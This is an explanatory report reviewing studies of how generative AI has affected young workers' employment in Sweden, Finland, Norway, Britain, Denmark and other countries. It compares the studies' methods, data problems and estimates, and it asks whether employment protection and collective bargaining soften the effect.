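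Remote work doesn't explain the fall in Swedish job adverts well either. If it were the cause, adverts should have fallen most after ChatGPT in exposed jobs that people can do from home. The researchers found no further fall in those jobs, but a fall of about 21 per cent in exposed jobs that people cannot do from home.

The same split by date gives a less clear answer for employment. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment in exposed jobs fell by about 1.2 per cent after the rate rise and by another 1 per cent on average after ChatGPT's release. The stronger evidence against interest rates as the cause is that the larger fall came in 2024 and 2025, and the Riksbank began cutting rates in May 2024.

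### Finland

Kauhanen and Rouvinen use Finland's income register, with data on about 1.3 million private-sector employees a month in the occupations they could score. Their data run to September 2025, three months beyond the Swedish data. They use the Eloundou score and the age bands of the American study.

The number of employees aged 26 to 30 fell slightly after 2022, while the number aged 50 and over rose by almost 20 per cent. But 26- to 30-year-olds did about as badly in the jobs least exposed to AI as in the most exposed, which points to demographic change. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment rose and fell with the seasons in every exposure group, and no lasting gap opened between the groups.

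Kauhanen and Rouvinen then looked for the most distinctive American pattern, the larger employment decline in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. They ranked occupations by the share of their Claude use that automates tasks and again found no lasting gap. Pay did not grow more slowly in exposed jobs either.

They also ran the Stanford group's within-firm regression and found that early-career employment in the more exposed occupations, if anything, rose relative to the least exposed. The regression excludes most small companies because it includes only firms with at least ten employees in every age group every month. A fall in hiring at small software firms would not appear in it, but should appear in the overall headcounts, which include private employers of all sizes.

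An earlier study by the same economists, *Assessing Early Labour Market Effects of Generative AI*, reached the same result with a different method, synthetic difference-in-differences. They compared exposed occupations with a weighted mix of less exposed ones that had followed a similar path before ChatGPT's release. Two years after the release, they found no significant difference in employment or wages between the two. The result was similar when they compared occupations within the same broad group.

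Differences in method don't easily explain the contrast between Sweden and Finland. Lodefalk and colleagues used a similar within-employer comparison. In their ProMarket essay, they report that the Swedish decline barely changed when they reweighted the data to match Finland's mix of industries and occupations and switched to the exposure score used in Finland.

### Norway

Hernæs and Kostøl have the most recent Nordic data, covering private-sector employees up to February 2026. Among all workers aged 21 to 60, employment grew by 0.1 per cent after October 2022 in the most exposed fifth of occupations and by 0.3 per cent in the least exposed fifth. The difference is 0.2 points, with a margin of error of almost 5 points either way. They update this estimate monthly, and it moved from +1.7 points in the data for January 2025 to −0.2 in the data for February 2026. That change is also well within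 the margin of error.

Among Norwegian workers aged 21 to 30, employment in the fifth most exposed to AI rose by an estimated 2 per cent relative to the least exposed fifth. The data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 2 per cent to a rise of about 6 per cent. On its face, this shows no clear effect and is precise enough to rule out a decline as large as the one reported in the United States. But the estimate depends on the assumption that employment in the two groups would have moved in parallel without AI, and the groups had already diverged and converged again before ChatGPT.

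Hernæs and Kostøl therefore recalculated the range, allowing the groups to diverge for other reasons by up to half their largest divergence before ChatGPT. This gave a range from a fall of about 20 per cent to a rise of about 35 per cent, which is why they describe their main result for young workers as an imprecise zero. With that much unrelated variation, an effect as large as the American one could go undetected in the Norwegian data.

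Hernæs and Kostøl do find declines among young workers in some occupations. The number of software developers aged 21 to 30 has fallen by about 18 per cent, after adjusting for the size of the age group, while the number of developers in their thirties and fifties has grown. Young customer service agents show a similar but milder pattern. The number of electricians in their twenties has barely changed, and the number of home health aides of that age has grown. The decline among young developers could come from AI, but Hernæs and Kostøl note that it could also come from a drop in demand for digital services after the pandemic, or from young people avoiding jobs they expect AI to take.

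Hernæs and Kostøl also closely replicated the American analysis, limited to 22- to 25-year-olds working full-time in larger firms. Until early 2025, employment in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations moved together. From spring 2025, the most exposed fifth fell behind, and by February 2026 the gap was about 35 log points, or roughly 30 per cent. That is more than twice the largest within-firm estimate the Stanford group has published for the United States.

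The estimate is shaky because it rests on the last ten months of data and has wide margins of error. The average gap since ChatGPT is 3 log points and could be zero. But Hernæs and Kostøl's main result for young people uses a ten-year age band, which could hide a fall confined to the youngest workers. Sweden's gap took over a year to appear after ChatGPT. If the late Norwegian gap persists, Norway will show a similar pattern to Sweden's, but later.

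Facius and Iacono (2026), in *Labor Market Consequences of Generative AI*, studied the same country with records going back to 2015, which cover a much longer period before ChatGPT. They used the within-firm comparison from the American study, a synthetic difference-in-differences across occupations, and a shift-share design. The shift-share design estimates each firm's exposure to AI from its mix of jobs and tests whether employment changed more at exposed firms. For 22- to 25-year-olds, all the estimates were small and none was robustly different from zero, although they tended to be negative.

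They also repeated the synthetic comparison with a false, earlier release date for ChatGPT. In most age groups, the false date produced larger estimates than the true one. Because the decline appeared before ChatGPT's release, it must come at least partly from an older trend.

However, Facius and Iacono's data end in March 2025, just before the gap that Hernæs and Kostøl found among 22- to 25-year-olds began to open, so the two Norwegian studies are compatible. Iacono told Norwegian SciTech News, in *AI Is Not Displacing Young Job Seekers* (2026), that "it is simply too early to tell" whether exposed occupations are becoming harder for young people to enter.

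According to Hernæs and Kostøl, another Norwegian study, by Vatne and colleagues at the consultancy Menon Economics, found that unemployment rose more between 2022 and 2025 in occupations where people use Claude more, but wages did not follow the same pattern.

### Britain

Britain has less complete data on its workforce by occupation, and researchers have mostly used online career profiles and job advertisements. The best-known study, by Bouke Klein Teeselink, an economist at King's College London, covers 75 million employment spells, each being one person's time in one job. He gives each firm an AI exposure score by averaging the scores of its employees' occupations, then compares more and less exposed firms before and after ChatGPT's release.

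In an interview with Singh (2026), *Bouke Klein Teeselink on AI, Automation, & the Future of Work*, Klein Teeselink said that firms more and less exposed to AI followed similar trends until ChatGPT's release, then gradually diverged. The more exposed firms hired fewer people, offered lower salaries and employed fewer junior staff. These differences appear in high-wage industries and occupations but not in low-wage ones.

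Other researchers cite very different estimates of the effect. For each standard deviation of exposure, Hernæs and Kostøl cite a 0.3 per cent fall in employment, and Kauhanen and Rouvinen cite a 0.4 per cent fall in junior positions. Serôdio, in *How the WFH factor complicates the AI jobs story*, gives a 4.5 per cent fall in total employment at "maximally exposed" firms, and Lodefalk and colleagues list a 5.8 per cent fall in junior roles.

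The larger and smaller figures are probably two versions of the same estimates, since 4.5 per cent is 15 times 0.3 and 5.8 per cent is between 14 and 15 times 0.4. The larger figures would fit a comparison between firms with the highest and lowest possible exposure scores, which would be about 15 standard deviations apart. If so, the difference between two ordinary British firms is a fraction of one per cent. The 5.8 per cent figure then can't be compared directly with Sweden's 5.5 per cent, which comes from comparing real groups of jobs within the same employers.

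Klein Teeselink does not think his results show that AI has replaced anyone yet. Firms may be holding back on hiring because they don't know how many people they will need in a few years. That would explain how hiring could slow before most firms had used AI much. It would also mean hiring could recover if managers decide they overestimated the technology.

Data on job advertisements show a similar pattern but do not include workers' ages. *Canaries in the column?* (Schlicht, 2026), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, combines several exposure scores and weights them to fit British jobs. From 2023 to early 2026, online adverts fell by 15 per cent in the most exposed third of occupation groups, 10 per cent in the middle third and 6 per cent in the least exposed third. Adverts for customer service and administrative jobs fell by more than a fifth.

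Schlicht found no such pattern when she sorted vacancies by industry. Professional services, for example, includes both accountants and building services staff, so an industry average combines jobs with very different exposure to AI. The same problem could weaken any study that measures exposure by industry, including some of the American ones.

She considers it premature to attribute the fall confidently to AI. British vacancies have nearly halved since 2022, but over the same period employers also corrected for over-hiring during the pandemic and faced an energy shock, higher minimum wages and higher payroll taxes. *How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI?* (2025) goes further, estimating that job postings in the second quarter of 2025 were 5.5 per cent lower than they would have been if hiring patterns from before ChatGPT had continued. It suggests that displacement may already outweigh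 productivity gains. The estimate relies on a strong assumption, because the other shocks could also have changed hiring patterns.

Serôdio, by contrast, points out that employment in the British occupations most exposed to AI has grown faster than in less exposed ones. The steepest job losses among 16- to 24-year-olds have been in transport, retail, hospitality and communications, which Serôdio ranks among the least exposed sectors. AI is therefore unlikely to be the main reason that young people in Britain are struggling to find work.

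AI could still be reducing junior hiring in software or finance. Higher wage costs may be shrinking youth employment in pubs and shops, which are less exposed to AI. If so, the raw gap between the more and less exposed groups, calculated as in the American research, would understate any effect of AI.

### Canada, Australia, Germany and Switzerland

The evidence for Canada and Australia comes from Lambert and Schindler, whose remote-work explanation for the United States is discussed above. They used 243 million matches between workers and employers and 407 million job postings from Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia, covering 2017 to 2025, according to the University of Warwick's *New research shows that remote work, not AI, is linked to declining early-career hiring*.

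In all four countries, the share of new hires who are early in their careers has fallen since 2019. Serôdio puts the fall at 8 to 11 percentage points, while the university describes it as 8 to 11 per cent. Serôdio also reports that entry-level hires have fallen by 14 to 29 per cent and senior hires have risen by 5 to 21 per cent.

Remote work and AI exposure, taken separately, predict the fall in junior share about equally well. An occupation one standard deviation higher on either measure lost between 1.4 and 1.9 points of its junior share. When Lambert and Schindler include both measures together, the remote-work effect holds steady and the AI effect drops to between −0.4 and +0.3 points. But the jobs people can do at home are largely the jobs AI can help with, and when two explanations overlap this much, the estimates tend to favour the one that is measured better. Whether people can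 work from home is easier to observe than whether AI could do part of their job. Swedish advert data also suggest that AI matters more than remote work, because the fall after ChatGPT was in exposed jobs that people cannot do from home.

Storm and colleagues (2025) studied Germany using administrative employment records and vacancy data. According to Kauhanen and Rouvinen's summary, the study found no meaningful displacement on average, but workers with deep knowledge of their field gained, while non-experts faced a higher risk of displacement. This resembles the American result because non-experts often include juniors, but the study compared skill levels and did not test age directly. The higher-risk group would therefore include a 45-year-old in a routine clerical job and might exclude a 24-year-old specialist.

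Serôdio cites a survey that asked firms in Britain, the United States, Germany and Australia how AI had changed their employment over the past three years. British firms reported an average fall of 0.14 per cent, and the effect was close to zero in all four countries. Managers may find it hard to say how many people they would have hired without AI, so the survey is better evidence against mass layoffs than against a slowdown in junior hiring.

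In Switzerland, young people themselves seem to have reacted to AI. Kauhanen and Rouvinen describe a study by Goller and colleagues (2025) of apprenticeships, which many Swiss teenagers enter straight from school. After ChatGPT's release, searches for apprenticeship vacancies fell substantially, especially for occupations that need strong cognitive and language skills. The number of contracts signed did not immediately fall, but the quality of applicants for jobs exposed to AI did.

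If able young people avoid occupations exposed to AI, employment there will fall behind even if employers want to hire as many people as before. Register data alone can't separate this from a fall in employers' demand for workers, which is a problem for studies that infer AI's effect from headcounts.

### The estimates side by side

The table lists the main estimates, with the American and Danish ones for comparison. A minus sign means that exposed jobs, firms or workers fell behind.

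| Country | Study | Data | Ages | Comparison | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Payroll records, 2021 to June 2026 | 22–25 | Two most exposed fifths against the rest, raw | −19% |
| United States | Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Same | 22–25 | Most against least exposed fifth, within firms | −7 log points |
| Sweden | Lodefalk and colleagues | Register, 2019 to June 2025 | 22–25 | Most exposed quarter against the rest, within employers | −5.5% by early 2025 |
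| Finland | Kauhanen and Rouvinen | Register, to September 2025 | 22–25 and 26–30 | More against least exposed fifths, within firms | No fall, possibly a small rise |
| Norway | Hernæs and Kostøl | Register, 2021 to February 2026 | 21–60 | Growth in most against least exposed fifth | 0.1% against 0.3% |
| Norway | Hernæs and Kostøl | Same | 21–30 | Most against least exposed fifth, within firms | +1%, could be zero |
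| Norway | Hernæs and Kostøl | Same, larger firms only | 22–25 | Most against least exposed fifth, within firms | −3 log points on average, about −35 by February 2026, both imprecise |
| Norway | Facius and Iacono | Register, 2015 to March 2025 | 22–25 | Three methods | Small falls, could be zero |
| Denmark | Humlum and Vestergaard | Survey linked to register | Several groups | Chatbot adopters against non-adopters | Effects on earnings and hours above 2% ruled out |
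| Britain | Klein Teeselink | Online profiles and adverts | Junior posts | More against less exposed firms | About −0.4% per standard deviation of exposure |
| Britain | Schlicht | Online adverts, 2023 to early 2026 | Not recorded | Most against least exposed third of occupation groups | −15% against −6% |
| Germany | Storm and colleagues | Administrative records and vacancies | Not tested directly | More against less exposed workers, by skill | No average effect, non-experts lose |
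| Britain, United States, Canada, Australia | Lambert and Schindler | Hiring records and adverts, 2017 to 2025 | Early career | AI exposure, adjusting for remote work | −0.4 to +0.3 points of the junior share of hires |

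## How much of the difference comes from how the studies were done?

The table above lists Denmark as a country where economists ruled out all but small effects. In the same study, they also found a fall in young workers' employment much like the American one. The two findings are compatible because they come from different comparisons.

### Two Danish results

Statistics Denmark can reach every Dane through an official digital mailbox. Humlum and Vestergaard used it to invite 115,000 workers to a survey in late 2023, and did the same in late 2024. They chose workplaces at random within eleven occupations where chatbots can save time, including accounting, law, software development, office work and teaching. At each workplace they invited everyone in the chosen occupation. About 25,000 people gave complete answers in each round, and the 2024 respondents come from 7,000 workplaces.

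Only about a fifth of the people the researchers invited gave complete answers, and people who like new technology might be more willing to answer questions about it. To check for this, they offered randomly chosen groups different prizes for taking part, from 1,000 to 10,000 kroner. Larger prizes raised the response rate by a few percentage points, but reported chatbot use was about the same in every group.

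They then linked the answers to the register of monthly earnings, hours and occupations, up to December 2024. The register also covers colleagues who did not answer the survey and people who have since left, so the researchers could follow whole workplaces as well as individuals.

About 43 per cent of employers encouraged staff to use chatbots, 21 per cent allowed it and 6 per cent banned it. Firm characteristics such as age, size and productivity explain only 1.3 per cent of the variation in encouragement within an occupation. Because similar firms made different choices, the workplaces that did not encourage chatbots are a reasonable comparison group.

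When Humlum and Vestergaard compare changes since November 2022, they find no difference in earnings between chatbot users and comparable non-users, and they can rule out average effects above 2 per cent on earnings or hours. The result is the same for people who use chatbots every day and for those who say they save more than an hour a day. Users whose employers encouraged chatbot use did earn about 9 per cent more than comparable non-users, and other users about 4 per cent more, but the register shows that both groups already earned more before ChatGPT existed.

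By December 2024, chatbot users had moved into new occupations more often than non-users, and those who moved had earnings growth 12 percentage points higher than other employed Danes. The method can therefore detect effects, although too few people switched to raise average earnings.

The results for workplaces matter most for the comparison with the United States. Total hours at workplaces that encouraged chatbots changed by no more than 2 per cent relative to the others. Their rates of job creation and job loss stayed the same, as did the mix of people they hired.

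Humlum and Vestergaard also repeated the American analysis on the Danish register, using the same age bands. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell in software development, law, marketing, IT support, journalism, human resources and financial advice. Across all eleven occupations, their share of employees was about 8 per cent in October 2022 and had fallen by about 0.6 percentage points by December 2024.

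The researchers then worked out how much of that fall the adopting workplaces could explain. Their estimates rule out a fall of more than a third of a point in the share of young workers at workplaces that encouraged chatbots, relative to the rest. If the share had fallen by that much at all of those workplaces, the national share would have fallen by 0.43 × 0.33, or about 0.14 points, which is less than a quarter of the actual fall.

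The finding of no effect in Denmark means that workplaces promoting AI did not cut young workers more than other workplaces did. The American raw gap of 19 per cent measures how far young workers in jobs exposed to AI fell behind other young workers, whatever their employers did with AI. On that measure Denmark also has a decline, at least in several occupations.

The Danish result for young workers is less precise than the 2 per cent figure suggests. Young workers make up 8 per cent of the workforce, so a third of a percentage point is about 4 per cent of the group. The data therefore rule out a 10 per cent cut in the young share at adopting workplaces, but not a 3 per cent cut. They also stop in December 2024, when the Swedish shortfall was still growing.

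### American firms that adopted AI

American economists have also compared firms that adopted AI with firms that had not, with conflicting results. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, used online résumés and job adverts covering about 65 million workers at more than 280,000 firms. They count a firm as an adopter once it has advertised for a "GenAI integrator", someone who builds generative AI into the firm's work. To find these adverts, they searched for AI keywords and then used a language model to check that each advert was for such a role. By March 2025, 10,433 firms qualified, or 3.7 per cent of the firms in the data. They employ 16 per cent of the workers, so they are mostly large.

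Junior employment at adopters and other firms moved in parallel from 2015 to 2022. It then fell at the adopters, and after six quarters it was about 9 per cent lower relative to the other firms, while senior employment kept growing. Comparing juniors with seniors inside the same firm also gave a relative fall of about 9 per cent. As in the payroll study, the cause was reduced hiring, and slightly fewer juniors left.

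Hosseini and Lichtinger also found that, after 2023, tasks that AI can do became rarer in adopters' adverts for junior posts, but they found no similar change for senior posts. This is stronger evidence that AI played a part than the headcounts alone, because a general hiring freeze would not obviously change what junior staff do.

In *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs*, Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026) found the opposite for one group of firms. Two of the researchers work for Ramp, which processes card payments and bills for companies and can see which customers pay AI suppliers. They count a firm as an adopter from the first of three consecutive months in which it spends at least $100 on AI. The researchers matched 21,559 firms to employment records and separated out the third of adopters that spent the most per employee. Those firms initially spent about $34 per employee a month, compared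 with about $3 at the other adopters.

Over the two years after adoption, headcount at the heavy spenders was on average 10.2 per cent higher than at similar firms that had not adopted yet, and entry-level headcount was 12 per cent higher. Lighter spenders saw no clear change in either.

| | Humlum and Vestergaard | Hosseini and Lichtinger | Kharazian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | Denmark | United States | United States |
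| Sign of adoption | Staff report that the employer encourages chatbots | Advert for an AI integrator | At least $100 a month on AI for three months |
| Comparison group | Workplaces that do not encourage chatbots | Firms without such an advert | Firms that adopted later |
| Young or junior workers | Share changed by less than a third of a point | Down about 9% after six quarters | Up 12% at heavy spenders, no clear change at others |

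Both American teams take their employment figures from Revelio Labs, which compiles online career profiles, so the source of the headcounts does not explain the conflict. But they studied very different firms. The heavy spenders in the Ramp data had 27 employees on average, and almost two-thirds were in information, finance or professional services. Their median growth was already about 9 per cent a year before they adopted AI, compared with under 2 per cent at firms that never did. A start-up that has just raised money may buy AI tools and hire staff in the same month, without either causing the other.

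The studies also look at different groups of workers. Kharazian and colleagues define entry-level staff as the two lowest of Revelio's seven seniority grades, which cover 42 per cent of employees at adopting firms. In Denmark, 22- to 25-year-olds make up 8 per cent of workers in the exposed occupations. Many of the entry-level workers at the heavy spenders must therefore be well past 25, and a firm could add several of them without hiring a new graduate.

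### What comparisons of adopters can miss

The start-up is an example of self-selection. Kharazian and colleagues knew that adopters were growing faster than firms that never adopted, so they compared early adopters with later ones. This comparison works well for the light spenders. The heavy spenders' headcount differed significantly from that of later adopters in three of the eleven months tested before adoption, so some of their later growth may have had other causes.

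The same problem could lead Hosseini and Lichtinger to overstate AI's effect on junior jobs, because a large firm may advertise for an AI integrator as part of a plan to cut costs. They find no sign that junior employment at adopters and non-adopters followed different trends before adoption, or that it responds more to interest rates at adopters. Neither test can detect a cost-cutting plan that began at the same time as the AI project.

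Hosseini and Lichtinger also identify AI adopters by their job adverts for integrators, so they miss firms whose staff simply use chatbots. In executive surveys that Kharazian and colleagues cite, about 78 per cent of American firms were using AI in November 2025, while in a Census Bureau survey the share was 17 to 20 per cent over the following months. Even on the lower figure, Hosseini and Lichtinger probably treat most firms that use AI as non-adopters. They accept that this pushes their estimate towards zero.

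The Danish comparison has a milder version of the problem. Where employers did nothing to promote chatbots, 41 per cent of workers had used one for work and 7 per cent used one daily. Where employers encouraged chatbots but offered no training or company version, 18 per cent used one daily. The estimate therefore compares workplaces that differ by about 11 percentage points in daily use, so any effect of AI on hiring would have to be large to show up in it.

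Employers' expectations are harder to account for. In Hosseini and Lichtinger's data, junior employment starts falling in early 2023, months after ChatGPT's release and too soon for most firms to have automated much. They suggest that firms stopped hiring for jobs they expected AI to take over, and Klein Teeselink offers a similar explanation for Britain. Because hiring and dismissing people is costly, an employer who expects to need fewer juniors in two years has a reason to stop recruiting now.

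Employers can stop hiring because of what they expect AI to do, even if they don't use it themselves. If adopters and non-adopters both stop hiring for this reason, comparing them won't show the effect. Humlum and Vestergaard name such hiring freezes as one possible cause of the Danish decline, along with the state of the economy. Their result is good evidence against the idea that Danish workplaces cut young staff because chatbots were doing their work. It is much weaker evidence on whether managers' expectations about AI have reduced hiring.

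Firms that adopt AI can also affect their competitors. The invented figures below show how misleading this can be. Two accounting firms each hired ten graduates a year before one of them adopted AI.

| What happens | Adopter hires | Other firm hires | Estimated effect of adoption | Change in total hires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both firms expect AI to replace juniors | 8 | 8 | 0 | −4 |
| Adopter takes clients from the other firm | 11 | 7 | +4 | −2 |
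| Other firm hires the graduates the adopter turned away | 6 | 14 | −8 | 0 |

The estimated effect doesn't match the change in total hires in any of the three cases. Economists call this the missing intercept, because the comparison measures the difference between two groups and leaves out any change that affected both.

Humlum and Vestergaard offer three reasons to think the problem is small in Denmark. The eleven occupations kept a steady 20 per cent of all Danish working hours and earnings. Of the non-users, 99.5 per cent said that chatbots had not affected their pay. And in the researchers' model of the labour market, adopters can affect other firms and workers only if their own employment or earnings change, and these did not. These arguments are good for people who already have jobs but weaker for graduates, who are too few to move a 20 per cent share much and whom the survey could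 not reach if no one had hired them. The model also leaves out firms that cut hiring because of what they expect AI to do.

Industry totals include both adopters and their competitors, so they avoid the problem. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) cites Johnston and Makridis, who found that American sectors more exposed to AI gained jobs up to 2024. However, they measured exposure to AI rather than its use, and a sector can gain jobs while hiring fewer young people.

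### One method on two continents

Researchers can also separate the effects of method and country by applying the same method in different places. Bagnoli and colleagues did this for the United States and the European Union, again using career profiles from Revelio Labs. They found similar shortfalls in both places for junior staff in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, after accounting for anything that affected a whole employer.

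The American and European results are also similar at entry level, Revelio's lowest grade, just below junior. Between October 2022 and October 2025, entry-level employment fell by 8.6 per cent in the American firms and 8.1 per cent in the European ones. Within firms, entry-level employment in the most exposed occupations fell behind that in the least exposed by 3.1 per cent in the United States and 3.2 per cent in the EU. If European institutions generally protected new entrants from AI, the European figures should be clearly smaller.

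Europe and America differ more in what happened to experienced workers. In customer service, the number of associates, the grade above junior, grew at European firms but did not clearly grow at American ones. Employment of senior staff in occupations exposed to AI tended to rise in Europe and fall at the 300 largest American firms.

The comparison has several limitations. The data cover only firms with more than 300 posts in the region, 3,907 in the United States and 2,150 in the EU, so they leave out small firms, which employ a large share of workers in countries such as Italy. A multinational with enough staff in both regions appears in both samples. Its American and European offices may follow the same hiring policy from headquarters, which would make the regions look alike whatever their labour laws. A pooled EU figure could also hide differences between countries.

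The choice of exposure score also affects the results. Bagnoli and colleagues first tried three scores on the thirty leading American companies in the Dow Jones index. With the Eloundou score, junior employment fell about 4 points more in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. The gap was about 3 points when they weighted tasks by working time, and more than 10 points when they used a score based on the tone of news coverage about AI and particular tasks.

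The researchers used the news-based score for the main comparison because, with that score, job losses rose with each step from the least to the most exposed fifth. This is a weak reason, since researchers who pick the score that best matches job losses will tend to find that losses follow exposure. The choice affects both continents alike, so it casts more doubt on the size of the two gaps than on their similarity.

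### Sweden's 37 per cent and 5.5 per cent

The Swedish study shows how much the choice of figure can matter within one country. Lodefalk and colleagues found that between October 2022 and early 2025, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by 44 per cent in the most exposed quarter of occupations and by 11 per cent in the other three quarters. The raw gap, calculated as for the United States, is 1 − 0.56/0.89, or about 37 per cent. When they compare groups within the same employer, they estimate a shortfall of 5.5 per cent.

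The raw gap is 19 per cent for young Americans and about twice as large for young Swedes, but the within-firm estimates for the two countries are close.

Even the two raw gaps are not fully comparable. The American exposed group is the top two-fifths of occupations, while the Swedish group is the top quarter of a different ranking. The Swedish series also ends more than a year earlier.

Part of the gap between 37 and 5.5 comes from the effect described earlier with the bank and the supermarket, where employers with many exposed jobs shrink as a whole. The Swedish regression also leaves out employers whose staff are all in exposed jobs or all in other jobs, because it compares the two groups within each employer. A small software firm that stopped hiring graduates could be left out for this reason.

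Part of the difference may also come from the arithmetic. Lodefalk and colleagues estimate changes in log(employees + 1), which lets them keep employers with no young workers in a given group of occupations. About 70 per cent of the entries for 22- to 25-year-olds are zeros. Suppose three of ten employers each have six young people in exposed jobs and the other seven have none. If the three each cut back to four, the total falls by a third, from 18 to 12. But log(5) − log(7) is about −0.34, so the average change over all ten employers is about −0.10, and the estimated fall would be about 10 per cent.

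The Stanford group instead uses Poisson regression, which does not dilute the change in this way. Lodefalk and colleagues say that the two methods give similar answers when the groups are large, and they consider theirs large. However, the average entry for this age group, including zeros, is fewer than two people. They plan to add Poisson estimates in a revision, which could change the 5.5 per cent figure a good deal.

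### Missing occupation codes

A more serious weakness affects both the raw Swedish figures and the 5.5 per cent figure. Occupations come from a separate annual register, and the latest one the researchers had was for 2023, so for 2024 and 2025 they used the most recent code they could find for each worker. The share of workers without a code was about 10 per cent up to 2023, then rose to 15 per cent in 2024 and 20 per cent in 2025. The shortfall among young workers appears and grows over the same two years.

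Old occupation codes could produce an apparent decline in young people's employment in exposed jobs. As an invented example, suppose 100 young Swedes hold exposed jobs, 25 at each age from 22 to 25, and employers keep hiring as before. The register's occupation codes stop at the end of 2023. A year later, the oldest 25 have turned 26 and left the age group, and 25 new 22-year-olds have taken exposed jobs. The register has no code for some of these newcomers and lists the others under the café or shop jobs they had as students. The measured number of young workers in exposed jobs falls to 75, while the true number is still 100.

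The real distortion must be smaller, because some newcomers already had exposed jobs in 2023 and some employers report codes early. But comparing workers inside the same employer doesn't remove it, because an accounting firm's new trainee, listed as a shop assistant, would count as one of the firm's less exposed staff. The problem would also be greatest for people in their twenties, who are most likely to be starting a career, and smallest for people over 40. The researchers attribute this same age pattern to AI.

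Lodefalk and colleagues defend their result on several grounds:

- Among young people who first appeared in the data in 2023, only 13 per cent were in the most exposed jobs, compared with 28 per cent of all workers. Most newcomers without a code would therefore be in less exposed jobs, and leaving them out should not create a shortfall in exposed ones. This is their best argument, but it does not cover people with an out-of-date code.
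- They argue that if the register lists a graduate under an old student job, the measured effect becomes smaller. The example above suggests the opposite, since each such graduate is missing from the count of exposed jobs.
- They describe their core results as strongest in 2023, when the codes were most complete. Their own half-yearly estimates show young workers in exposed jobs slightly ahead in 2023 and behind only from 2024.
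- They find no evidence that the share of missing codes changed differently in exposed and less exposed occupations. That is hard to establish for people whose occupation is unknown.

In a note to one of their charts, the researchers accept that missing codes account for part of the accelerating decline from 2024, but they do not estimate how much. They could find out by repeating the analysis as if the register had stopped in 2019. If a shortfall then appeared in 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT, the old codes would be the likely cause. Adding the 2024 occupation register would be better still. The team has also issued the paper through the Ratio Institute in Stockholm, but no version with revised estimates seems to have appeared.

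For now, the Swedish decline is weaker evidence than the American one. It may be real, since hiring also fell in the United States, where the payroll data record job titles as they change. But Sweden is the main reason to think Nordic countries with similar institutions have had very different experiences, and part of that difference may come from how the researchers assigned workers to occupations.

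### Scores, age bands and employers left out

Researchers' smaller choices also affect their results. The choice of exposure score matters in Sweden, as it does in the American data. Lodefalk and colleagues tried eight variations on their analysis of job adverts, and the estimated change after ChatGPT ranged from a fall of about 9 per cent to a rise of about 2 per cent. The fall was statistically significant in only two variations, one that used a broader measure of AI and one that split occupations into thirds instead of quarters.

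In a review for Brookings, the economist Jed Kolko notes that several clerical occupations rank high on scores of what AI could do and low on scores of how much people use it. A country with many office clerks could therefore look heavily or barely exposed, depending on which score a study uses.

The age band and the period studied also affect the results, as the Norwegian findings for people in their twenties and for 22- to 25-year-olds show. Among Swedes aged 26 to 30, the average change in exposed jobs over the whole period after ChatGPT's release is zero, although the group was well behind by early 2025.

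Results also depend on which employers a study covers. The Finnish study and the main Norwegian one leave out the public sector, while the Swedish register includes it. In the Danish survey, 79 per cent of teachers and about half of office clerks work for public employers, compared with almost no software developers. In the American household survey, young people in exposed jobs did better in education, health and public administration than elsewhere. A study limited to private firms should therefore be more likely to find a decline.

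The American payroll sample covers only firms that stayed with ADP throughout, so it leaves out firms that closed and firms that started after 2021. The heavy spenders in the Ramp data are small and fast-growing, the sort of firm most likely to be missing. The American gap overstates the loss if new companies are hiring some of the young people whom older ones turn away, and understates it if the firms that closed were losing business to AI.

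The Danish survey has a related gap. Humlum and Vestergaard sampled people who worked in exposed occupations in June 2024, so a company that had already replaced its whole customer support team could not appear among the customer support workplaces, although it would be the clearest case of displacement.

None of these choices easily explains the Finnish result, because Kauhanen and Rouvinen followed the American design closely and still found no decline. If method explains the difference between Finland and Sweden, the problem is more likely to be the Swedish occupation codes than the Finnish design.

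## Do employment protection and collective bargaining soften the effect?

Kauhanen and Rouvinen attribute the lack of a gap in Finland partly to policy, but they did not test whether policy caused it. The idea is plausible because dismissal rules differ so much. A Finnish employer who wants to dismiss one person for economic reasons must first consult a third party or get permission. An American employer can dismiss someone after four years in the job without owing notice or severance pay. But safer jobs for existing staff would not by themselves explain why 22-year-olds, many of whom no employer has hired yet, do better in Finland.

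### How each institution could help

Employment protection makes dismissal more expensive. *Recent trends in employment protection legislation* (Georgieff, 2026) compares the rules in 36 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. On average, dismissing a worker costs about one month's pay in notice and severance after nine months in the job, 2.4 months' pay after four years and 6.5 months' pay after twenty. Protection therefore grows with time in the job, and a 23-year-old gets little. Even without such protection, experienced Americans in jobs exposed to AI have kept pace with other workers, so dismissal law can't be the only thing that keeps older staff in work.

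Seniority rules make young workers more likely to lose their jobs when firms cut staff. Swedish law requires employers to dismiss their most recent recruits first, although they can exempt a few key people and a collective agreement can change the order. A firm that cuts its accountants from ten to eight will usually lose its two newest, even if they are good at using AI. Georgieff also cites French research suggesting that firms may dismiss younger workers when the law protects their older colleagues more strongly. But seniority rules explain little of the Swedish shortfall. Departures changed only about a quarter as much as hires, so even if every extra departure was a last-in, first-out dismissal, such dismissals would account for only about a fifth of the combined change.

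In the Nordic countries, unions and employers' organisations negotiate minimum pay for whole industries. If a chatbot takes over half of a clerk's work, an agreement can stop the employer from cutting the clerk's pay. The agreement also sets minimum starting pay, and if AI makes a trainee worth less to the firm than that minimum, the firm has no reason to hire one. Steady pay in Finnish jobs exposed to AI is weak evidence that bargaining protected it, because base pay has also barely changed in exposed jobs in the United States, where few private employers negotiate with unions.

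Works councils, elected bodies that represent staff, can influence how an employer introduces AI. Dutch councils have a right to advise on such decisions. VU Amsterdam quotes two specialists, Popma and Damen, who want guidelines for councils because the legislation has no clear criteria for judging AI's impact on employees. The American declines in employment are largest where people use AI to automate tasks, so a council could matter a good deal if it steered a bank towards tools that help staff draft letters and away from tools that answer customers unaided. But none of the national studies compares workplaces with and without a council.

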